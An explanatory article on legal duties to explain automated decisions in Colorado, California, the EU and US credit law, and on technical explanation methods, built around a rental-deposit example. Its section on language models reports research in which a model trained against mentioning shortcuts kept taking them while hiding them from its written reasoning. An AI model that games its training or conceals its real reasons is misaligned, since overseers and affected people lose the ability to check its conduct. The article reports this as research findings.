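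California's threshold gives businesses a reason to train their reviewers and give them real authority, and an applicant may well prefer a careful human decision to a letter about a careless one. But she can't tell whether the decision she got was careful. A landlord that wrongly believes its reviews are good enough will send no notice, and without a notice she is unlikely to question them. Colorado's presumption at least gives the landlord a reason to keep evidence.

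Some businesses would like Colorado's rules to be closer to California's. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, asked the department to adopt a standard based on human involvement and to recognise that automatically sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That may be true when a person examines every case with equal care, but it is less convincing if a rental application marked "needs further checks" waits a week while the landlord lets the flat to somebody else.

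### Notices before use

Colorado requires a clear and conspicuous notice that the deployer used or will use covered software, with instructions for finding out more. A public posting is enough, so the applicant may get little more than a sentence and a link. The state's August draft would also require the notice to use plain language, work for people with disabilities and on small screens, and be available in the languages the landlord ordinarily uses with customers. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, welcomed the last requirement because the department had considered a fixed list of languages.

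California requires much more. A business must give its notice prominently, at or before the point when it collects the personal information it plans to process. As Zweifel-Keegan summarises it, the notice must cover:

- which kinds of personal information influence the result;
- what the software produces and what the business does with it;
- whether the output is the only factor, and what part a human plays;
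- the right to opt out, and how the business will decide about people who do;
- the right to obtain information about the system, and a statement that the business may not retaliate.

The opt-out matters most, because it lets an applicant who receives advance notice refuse the tool without having to look for another flat. But the right has large exceptions. A business may instead offer an appeal to a human after the decision. It need not offer an opt-out or an appeal for a tool that it uses solely to assess ability to perform in hiring or admissions, if the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many job applicants will therefore receive a detailed description of the tool but have no right to opt out of it.

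The EU's AI Act divides these notices between two articles. Article 50 requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and any emotion recognition or biometric sorting. People must get this information by their first interaction or exposure. The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before Article 50 took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

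If the applicant asks a letting agency's chatbot about the flat, Article 50 entitles her to know that she is talking to software, but not that other software is scoring her.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people that they are using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must also inform workers and their representatives. The EU postponed Article 26, along with other provisions, to 2 December 2027.

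The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018, partly fills the gap. An organisation that makes significant decisions by solely automated means must tell people so when it collects their data and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. But on its face, "solely" is a much higher threshold than Article 26's "assist".

### The older American model: reasons for refusing credit

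The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 it gave applicants a right to know why they were refused credit. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender may not just tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The regulation's official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

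The commentary also describes ways to find the reasons behind a score. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people whose total was at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant got 20 points for payment history and 18 for length of employment, while people who barely passed averaged 38 and 22. She fell 18 points short on payment history and 4 short on employment, so payment history is the main reason. The method is clear because a traditional scorecard awards separate points for each factor. In a model whose inputs interact, there may be no separate points to compare, and the reasons other methods produce may be unreliable.

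Even when a lender uses a simple scorecard, an applicant can learn little from the reasons it gives. Under the commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. She can usually guess that, but she will not learn how much longer would have been enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in a 2022 circular. It said that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A circular is only guidance, which an agency can withdraw, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation. That duty was still in force in 2026, when Colorado's department drafted its own rules around it and lenders asked for closer alignment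 between the two.

The act covers credit, which usually doesn't include an ordinary rental deposit. But under a related law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who sets worse terms partly because of a credit or tenant-screening report must tell the applicant which company supplied the report and that this company did not make the decision. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance for landlords lists a larger deposit among the decisions that require this notice. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. This helps her find somebody else's missed payment in her file, even if she learns little from the notice about the landlord's reasoning.

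### Colorado's disclosure after an adverse outcome

Colorado extends the credit model to housing, jobs, schooling, insurance and other fields. A deployer must send its disclosure within 30 days of the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's bill summary describes the disclosure as a plain-language account of the software's role. The attorney general's rules fill in the details, most fully in the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*.

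Under that draft, the landlord must describe the decision and the roles that the software and any human reviewer played in it. The landlord must also state the principal reasons "with specificity", such as "credit score and length of employment". As in credit law, a reference to internal standards or policies is not enough.

The draft is stricter about inferences, which are conclusions the software draws about someone from other data. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant because of the socioeconomic status the software inferred from their employment history and location. The employer must disclose the inference as well as the data behind it. This requirement is probably the most valuable part of the draft, because a letter that mentioned only employment history and location would be accurate but would hide that the employer rejected the applicant for seeming poor.

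A deployer that relied on a risk score must disclose the score and identify the personal data used to produce it. The draft's example is the same as the rental case, including the score of 82 and the doubled deposit, except that the score predicts property damage instead of missed rent. The landlord must tell the tenant the score, what it predicts and which two kinds of data produced it.

Under the draft, a deployer must name any single fact that led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580. If it refused someone because information was missing, it must say what it needed, but it does not have to accept that information until the person requests a human review. A job applicant who forgot to attach a licence may therefore have to start a formal challenge to submit it.

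The applicant can then ask for the software's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of the personal data used. The August draft required the landlord to make this information available immediately through a link, while the adopted rules, according to Staney, allow 15 days after a request. The August and October drafts both required deployers to identify sources by name.

Crenshaw called this infeasible for businesses with long chains of suppliers and asked that they be allowed to name only categories of sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies". Tracing every original source may be hard, but a category would be little help to the applicant, who needs to know which company has the wrong payment on file.

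The reasons given may still be too vague to dispute. Thornhill's comment, published by Contestability, uses the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". If she knew that the employer had recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she could dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. By this standard, the draft's model answer of "credit score and length of employment" is inadequate because it names the topics but not what was wrong with either.

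Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. In the rental case, the applicant's history and credit score produced the 82, but the deposit doubled because the landlord had chosen a cutoff of 70. The August draft doesn't clearly require the landlord to disclose that cutoff. The closest rule covers automatic denials, and the landlord didn't deny her the flat. The draft allows but doesn't require the landlord to tell her how common each score is, which would help her make sense of an 82. She could therefore receive a compliant letter and still not know how far she was from qualifying for the normal deposit.

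### When the deployer cannot explain the result

A provision in the August draft could affect which software a deployer buys. A deployer does not comply if it cannot explain how the software materially influenced the decision or how it used the person's data. It also does not comply if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the software's influence on an adverse outcome. A deployer that says the model is too complex to explain is therefore admitting a violation, much as a lender was under the federal circular.

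The duty to explain arises only after an adverse outcome, but the landlord can't know in advance which applicants will get one. In practice, the landlord would need to be sure it could explain any score before using the software. A disclosure rule would therefore limit which technology could be used, without the state having to list permitted models or decide how accurate they must be. Deployers would also have a reason to demand explanations from developers, who are better placed to provide them.

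The draft gives deployers only limited help with those demands. It says developers "should" include instructions, "as appropriate", for working out the main factors behind an output, but the deployer's duty is unqualified. If the developer's instructions are poor, the landlord must get better ones or stop using the score to avoid breaking the rule. This makes sense if landlords can choose among several suppliers, but a landlord with six flats probably has little bargaining power with any of them.

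A landlord might also comply only in appearance. A developer can easily supply software that prints two plausible reasons next to every score, and only an inspector could tell whether they were the real ones. The provision would therefore probably rule out tools that give no reasons, but it would do much less to prevent the use of tools that give wrong ones.

The provision comes from the August draft, so a deployer would need to check its wording against the rules adopted in November. Even without the provision, the statute would have some of the same effect, because it requires a description of the software's role, and a landlord can hardly write one without knowing what the score did.

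### Europe's right to an explanation

In the EU, the main right to an explanation comes from data protection law. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a significant, solely automated decision about them. For years it was unclear whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular result. The EU Court of Justice largely answered this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

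The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, to conclude that CK was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide meaningful information about the logic behind its assessment.

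The company challenged the order, arguing that it had trade secrets to protect. In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had violated the GDPR because it had neither provided the information nor adequately justified withholding it. The judgment was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused. The city considered that the company had already done enough, although the company had supplied nothing further. CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the Court of Justice what an adequate explanation must contain and how to deal with the alleged trade secrets.

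The Court of Justice held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a specific result, so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. The Court linked this duty to the GDPR's rights to express a view on an automated decision and to contest it, because people cannot use those rights effectively without understanding how the company reached the decision.

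The GDPR requires the information to be concise and easy to understand. The Court found that a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step. Having a complicated system does not exempt a company from the duty.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The rental applicant, for example, could be told that she would have scored 64 without the missed payment. She would then know what to check and whether checking is worth the trouble, which she couldn't learn from Colorado's list of data types. But a single statement of this kind leaves out a lot, including any other change that would have had the same effect.

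The Court held that a company does not always have to reveal its trade secrets to the customer. It must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A member state cannot settle the matter in advance, as Austrian law did by generally denying access if it would endanger a business secret.

The European procedure is better than the one in Colorado's August draft because someone independent judges the trade secret claim. Under the Colorado draft, a deployer can withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the applicant it is doing so. The landlord would then judge its own claim unless the attorney general looked into it. The European procedure can be slow, though. In CK's case, which was over a contract worth €10 a month, more than five years passed between the Austrian judgment and the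 European one.

The right still applies only to solely automated decisions, but the Court of Justice interpreted that condition broadly in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). A bank had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA withheld details of how it had calculated the score and argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

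Without the SCHUFA ruling, nobody would have owed the explanation. The bank made the final decision but didn't know how the score worked, while SCHUFA knew but could say that it hadn't decided anything. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. If an outside firm calculates a rental applicant's score of 82 and the landlord nearly always follows the firm's scores, a European applicant can ask that firm to explain, even though a letting agent glanced at the number. In Colorado, the applicant gets her explanation from the landlord, who may first have to get it from the developer.

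### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that based a decision on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

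Article 86 would therefore cover a decision by an employee who studied the score and made up their own mind, as long as the decision was still based on the output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for automated decisions and Article 86 mainly covers decisions a person makes with a system's help. "The main elements of the decision" should also include the landlord's own cutoff, since the deposit would not have doubled without it.

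The rental score is less clearly high-risk. The Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and one of its recitals mentions access to housing as a reason for listing them. A score that predicts missed rent fits that description fairly well, but one that predicts damage to the flat, as in Colorado's example, fits it badly.

It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, with the remedies. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter and do not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027. A deployer can argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An affected person is probably safer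 assuming this is correct and relying on the GDPR in the meantime.

### The letter to the rental applicant

The table below sets out, sentence by sentence, a notice that a Colorado landlord might send the applicant. It assumes that an employee glanced at the score, that the doubled deposit counts as an adverse outcome, and that the landlord used a credit report. The Colorado entries follow the August draft, but the last two sentences of the notice go beyond it.

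| Sentence | What requires it |
|---|---|
| "We use software to help set deposits. Follow this link to find out more." | Colorado's notice before use, which the landlord can post publicly |
| "Your deposit for Flat 4 is two months' rent instead of one." | Colorado: a description of the decision |
| "Software gave you a risk score, and an employee saw it before setting the deposit." | Colorado: the role of the software and of any human reviewer |
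| "The main reason was your score of 82 out of 100 for risk of missed rent, based on your rental history and credit score." | Colorado: the principal reason, the score and the data behind it |
| "This page explains how to get the software's name, version and developer, and the sources of your data." | Colorado: instructions for obtaining more information |
| "You can ask for your data, correct factual errors and, where commercially reasonable, ask a person to reconsider." | Colorado: an explanation of her rights |
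| "Our credit report came from Bureau X, which did not make this decision. You can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute errors." | The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| "We double the deposit for any score of 70 or more." | Nothing clearly in Colorado; in the EU, probably Article 86 once it applies |
| "Without the missed payment recorded in March, you would have scored 64 and paid the normal deposit." | Nothing in Colorado; in the EU, one way to satisfy the GDPR |

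The last sentence would help her most, because she would know at once that the payment wasn't hers and that correcting it would halve her deposit. With the Colorado sentences alone, she would have to request her data, find the payment and guess how much it mattered.

Under the August draft, a landlord that must send an applicant a federal credit-report notice could use it to satisfy Colorado's duty too, without adding Colorado's specific reasons. The landlord would have to send the notice within 30 days and add the instructions for getting more information and the explanation of her rights. The federal notice would have to include any credit score the landlord relied on and the main factors behind that score, but not necessarily the 82. A landlord that checks an applicant's credit report may therefore owe her a less specific explanation than one that relies only on her application form.

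## Why complex models are hard to explain

A landlord that has to give specific reasons for a score must first identify them. Traditional scorecards assign separate points to each factor, but many newer scoring models don't. In these models, the effect of each input depends on the values of the others, so the score isn't a sum of separate contributions that could serve as reasons. Researchers have developed several methods for dividing the score among the inputs, but these can give different answers about the same person and the same model.

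### Inputs that interact

Suppose the developer of the rental software can rerun it with altered data. An applicant with an average rental history and an average credit score gets 40. The developer then swaps in the woman's own data, one input at a time, with these (invented) results:

| | Average credit score | Her credit score |
|---|---|---|
| **Average rental history** | 40 | 50 |
| **Her rental history** | 55 | 82 |

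Her rental history alone adds 15 points and her credit score alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, she would have scored 65 and paid the normal deposit. The other 17 points come from the combination of the two. An interaction like this can make sense, since a tenant who has fallen behind before and can't easily borrow may be a worse risk than either fact alone suggests. But any split of the 17 points between her rental history and her credit score depends on a convention, because neither adds those points without the other.

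With two inputs, the landlord could avoid the problem by sending her the whole table. Ten inputs would produce 1,024 combinations, and thirty would produce more than a billion. An explanation has to leave out almost all of them, and the choice of explanation method determines which ones.

### Dividing the score with Shapley values

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known kind uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's joint gains among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the gain. The calculation starts with a comparison applicant, switches in the real applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much the score changes each time. Because the changes depend on the order of the switches, the method averages them over every possible order.

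Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula as:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and d is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison values, so the last bracket is the change in score from adding input i to S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

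With two inputs there are only two orders, and each counts for half:

- Rental history: ½ × (55 − 40) + ½ × (82 − 50) = 23.5
- Credit score: ½ × (50 − 40) + ½ × (82 − 55) = 18.5

The shares add up to 42, the difference between the woman's score of 82 and the average applicant's 40. Each input's share is its own effect plus half of the 17 shared points. By this method, her rental history is the main reason for her score.

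Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that the shares add up to the total. His proof doesn't determine whom to compare the applicant with. The developer might choose a typical applicant who qualified for the normal deposit. That person scores 20, which would rise to 30 with the woman's rental history or 48 with her credit score. The woman's own score is still 82.

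- Rental history: ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (82 − 48) = 22
- Credit score: ½ × (48 − 20) + ½ × (82 − 30) = 40

Now her credit score is the main reason by a wide margin, although her file and the model have not changed. The 2022 paper *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* warns that the choice of comparison heavily influences the shares and that the criteria for choosing one can be unclear.

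American credit law doesn't settle the choice either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the official commentary on credit refusals offers two comparisons, one with all applicants and one with those who barely passed. The paper favors the second, because a refusal letter should show where someone fell short of qualifying. This argument is convincing and counts against both of the comparisons above. The typical successful applicant, at 20, is far from the cutoff of 70. If the comparison were with someone who scored 69, the method would have only 13 points to divide among the reasons and might rank them differently again.

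The developer must also decide which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) reports that the most important input can change depending on whether the method explains a probability, the same probability on another scale, or the final yes-or-no decision. In the rental case, the woman cares about her deposit, so the developer could explain an output that is 1 if the deposit doubles and 0 if it doesn't. Her score passes 70 only when both inputs are combined, so each gets a share of one half, whichever comparison applicant the developer uses. Depending on the developer's choices, the same formula can attribute the result mainly to her rental history, mainly to her credit score, or equally to both.

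Real models have many more inputs than a letter can mention, so developers group them into reasons such as "payment history". As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, a group's share generally differs from the sum of its members' shares. A developer that groups the inputs before calculating shares may therefore report a different main reason from one that calculates each input's share and then adds them up.

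Splitting shared points can also hide the most useful reason. Shanklin and colleagues give an example based on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for credit refusals. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley method gives 2 units to each of the interacting factors, so if a letter has room for only two reasons, they will be late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the risk by the full 4 units. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

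Shanklin and colleagues show that reporting how much each factor would matter if it alone changed can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the report would attribute the penalty to neither factor.

### Asking what would have changed the result

Counterfactual explanations, which the EU Court of Justice suggested might be enough in CK's case, avoid dividing the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), an algorithm usually searches for a version of the person's data that changes the result while staying as close as possible to the original. The algorithm only has to rerun the model, so nobody needs to understand how the model works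 inside.

The table of four scores contains two counterfactuals. With an average rental history the applicant would have scored 50, and with an average credit score she would have scored 55. Either change would have brought her below the cutoff of 70 and halved her deposit. These counterfactuals are clearer than a statement that her rental history accounts for 23.5 points, and they show which side of the cutoff she would have been on. But they don't rank the two reasons, since either change would have been enough. Smaller changes may work too. Deleting only the missed payment that belongs to somebody else gives a score of 64, the figure in the earlier sample letter.

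The landlord still has to choose which of these statements to send. It can truthfully tell her that an average credit score would have been enough, but she may then spend a year improving her credit and never discover the false entry in her rental history. Huang and Grote call counterfactuals an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data. The search looks for a small change that alters the result, and it cannot identify which facts in the file are wrong.

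Huang and Grote also separate recourse, which helps someone get a different decision next time, from contestation, which gives them grounds to have the original decision revoked. Advising the applicant to improve her credit gives her only recourse. Huang and Grote propose a partial remedy, which is to let people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. This would suit the applicant because she knows the payment isn't hers. She could remove it, see the score fall to 64, and attach the result to her complaint.

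Counterfactuals can cause mistakes because they look easy to understand. Someone who reads that a credit score of 650 would have been enough will naturally assume that 660 would be too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that in a model with a complicated boundary between acceptance and refusal, a slightly different or even larger improvement may not have the same effect. The counterfactual itself gives the applicant no indication of this.

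| Statement to the applicant | What she can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Compared with the average applicant, your rental history added 23.5 points and your credit score 18.5." | Both inputs counted against her, her rental history slightly more | The 17 shared points, the cutoff, the wrong entry |
| "Compared with people who paid the normal deposit, your rental history added 22 points and your credit score 40." | Her credit score was the larger difference | The same, and the fact that another comparison reverses the order |
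| "With an average credit score, you would have scored 55 and paid the normal deposit." | One change that would have been enough | The other changes that would have been enough, including removal of the wrong entry |
| "Without the missed payment in March, you would have scored 64 and paid the normal deposit." | Exactly which record to dispute | Whether the score predicts missed rent well, and why the cutoff is 70 |

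### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often the choice of method matters. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four data sets, including records of 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, and the other four measure, in different ways, how the output responds to small changes in the inputs.

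For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which had more inputs. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. But the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP nearly matched for a model that recognised objects in photographs.

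In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a less alarming explanation, that the methods often calculate different things. One method might show what would happen if the applicant's credit score rose slightly, and another how much her credit score contributes to her 82 relative to the average applicant. Both answers could be right. The paper advises checking that two methods explain the same output against the same comparison before treating a conflict as evidence that either is wrong. This is good advice for a data scientist, but it helps the applicant very little, because her letter says "the main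 reason was" and she can't tell which quantity the landlord means.

Changing the model can change the explanation even if the decisions stay the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) applied one explanation method to different models trained on 24 data sets. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the method ranked the importance of inputs very differently for two models that made the same predictions. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type but often disagreed between decision-tree models and linear models. In one illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions carry the most weight in one explanation and age in the other.

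Both explanations in that illustration could be correct, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But a list of reasons describes the software the landlord bought, and it may reveal little about the tenant or about why people miss rent. If the landlord changed suppliers, the same woman could get the same 82 for different reasons. People who control an explanation can also make it misleading by designing it to show acceptable reasons for a decision made for other reasons.

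### Whether people understand the explanations

Even a correct explanation can lead its reader to a wrong conclusion. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an imaginary application for a higher credit card limit, which a neural network had scored using six inputs. The participants saw a chart of feature attributions, a counterfactual, and a graph of how the score would move if one input changed. They generally read this information correctly, but when a question went beyond what an explanation covered, they often invented an answer without noticing. For instance, they might treat the shape of the graph as evidence of how important an input was.

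Giving the participants more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that told people what an explanation could not show before offering one that could. In an online experiment with 316 participants, the chatbot made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. A landlord could copy part of this by adding a sentence to its letter, such as "This list does not show what you would need to change."

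*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats in an experiment with 236 people, who estimated house prices with the help of a model. They were randomly assigned to see no explanation, feature attributions, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual that gave ranges of values. Only the group shown ranges made significantly better estimates than the group shown no explanation. The paper describes this as clear superiority, but it reports no statistically significant difference between the types of explanation. When participants later had to predict the model's estimate for a house without being shown that estimate, none of the three types of explanation had made them better at it.

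Smaller findings don't point to one best format either. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. Lay readers in *ContextualSHAP* (2025) rated attribution charts as easier to understand when they came with written text, although these ratings don't prove that the readers understood the charts. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) consulted experts about explanations under EU data protection law, and they described Shapley charts as confusing, uninformative or "too difficult for me".

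One of those experts added that customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation. That seems right for the rental applicant, who needs to notice that one of the late payments isn't hers but doesn't need to learn how the model weighs them. Tests of whether people can interpret a chart or estimate a price may therefore be weak evidence of whether a letter would help her. A more relevant experiment would put a false entry in each participant's file and count how many people found it with each type of letter.

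Explanations also go to the employee who reviews the score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recruited 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who carried out 3,735 case reviews. Some reviews came with no explanation and others with one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in the missing inputs. No version made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and has no obvious interest in finding that explanations don't help. If the result holds for rentals, a bar chart beside the score of 82 may make the landlord's employee more confident in the decision without improving it.

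### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should instead build models people can understand. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it in some cases, because an explanation that matched it in every case would be the model itself. The person reading the explanation can't tell whether it differs from the model in her own case.

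A readable model can include interactions. The landlord could use a printed grid with bands of rental history down the side, bands of credit score along the top and a score in each cell. The applicant could find her score of 82 and look at the neighbouring cells to see what would bring it under 70, without needing a Shapley value or a search for counterfactuals. This works only with a small number of inputs that mean something to the reader. A grid with thirty dimensions would be no easier to read than a neural network.

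The standard objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues, for example, write that complex models such as deep neural networks often outperform simpler ones. But *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box, and that most people who use machine learning don't try to build a readable alternative.

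Some evidence supports Rudin's view. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, with a simple formula based on age and number of previous convictions. Both were correct about two-thirds of the time. In the same year, the credit-scoring company FICO supplied data for a competition on explaining black-box models. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and reported that it was as accurate as the best black boxes they could build.

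Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that a more complex model predicted defaults on American mortgages somewhat better than a standard statistical formula, although Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit. A small improvement in accuracy can be worth a lot of money to a bank with a million loans but almost nothing to a landlord with six flats. For photographs, recordings and free text, no simple formula comes close to the accuracy of a large neural network.

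The loss of accuracy from transparency therefore varies from case to case. For a score based on a few dozen facts in a table, it may be close to zero, and a developer can measure it by training a readable model on the same data. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. This seems a reasonable demand of a company that sells tenant scores, since it would have to run the comparison only once for all its customers.

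People may still miss errors in a readable model. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. Some philosophers also argue that a model's record on test cases is enough to justify trusting it, so its opacity doesn't matter. Huang and Grote accept that specialists normally establish reliability this way, but they treat whether an individual has grounds to contest a decision as a separate question. A model that is right about 95 per cent of tenants may still be wrong about a particular tenant, who can't find that out from its overall record.

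### Language models and the reasons they give

A landlord might instead paste the application, the references and a few emails into a large language model and ask for a risk rating with reasons. The model will produce a fluent paragraph that addresses the applicant's own circumstances, but the reasons may be plausible without being the real ones. A language model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its output, one piece of text at a time, and the explanation doesn't have to be based on a record of what determined the rating.

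Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises two early ways of testing this. Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in their questions, for example by suggesting a wrong answer, and found that the suggestion could change the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning had probably not mattered much. The results varied by model and task.

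Newer models give more faithful explanations, but not faithful enough for a refusal letter. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned a hint they had relied on less than 20 per cent of the time. Other studies have found reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes evidence that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the answer it displays. A landlord would naturally copy the displayed answer into her letter, so the applicant may receive the less faithful explanation.

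Training can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a good grade in training without properly doing the task) accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning. During training, references to shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while signs of actual shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

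This training run was small and did not contribute to any released product. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. A developer of rental software could make the same mistake by penalising a model for writing that an applicant's nationality counted against her. The model might learn to leave nationality out of its reasons and still use it in its ratings. The letters would look better, but an inspector would lose a useful clue to how the model rated applicants.

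There are more reliable ways to use language models in explanations. Xuan and colleagues used one to interpret people's questions and choose a suitable explanation method, but ordinary software computed the result from the scoring model, so the language model could not make up the numbers. This doesn't help if the language model itself produced the rating, because there is no separate scoring model to query.

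In that case, the landlord can test the stated reasons by changing the facts. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a test that alters the factors the model's reasoning presented as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the stated reason was the missed payment, the landlord can remove it from the application and run the model again. The landlord should also change something the model didn't mention, such as the applicant's name, as James Coleman did when he applied for the same job as Rashad and as James. Language models can give different answers to identical requests, so the landlord needs to run each version several times before reading much into a difference.

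### What researchers can learn from inside a model

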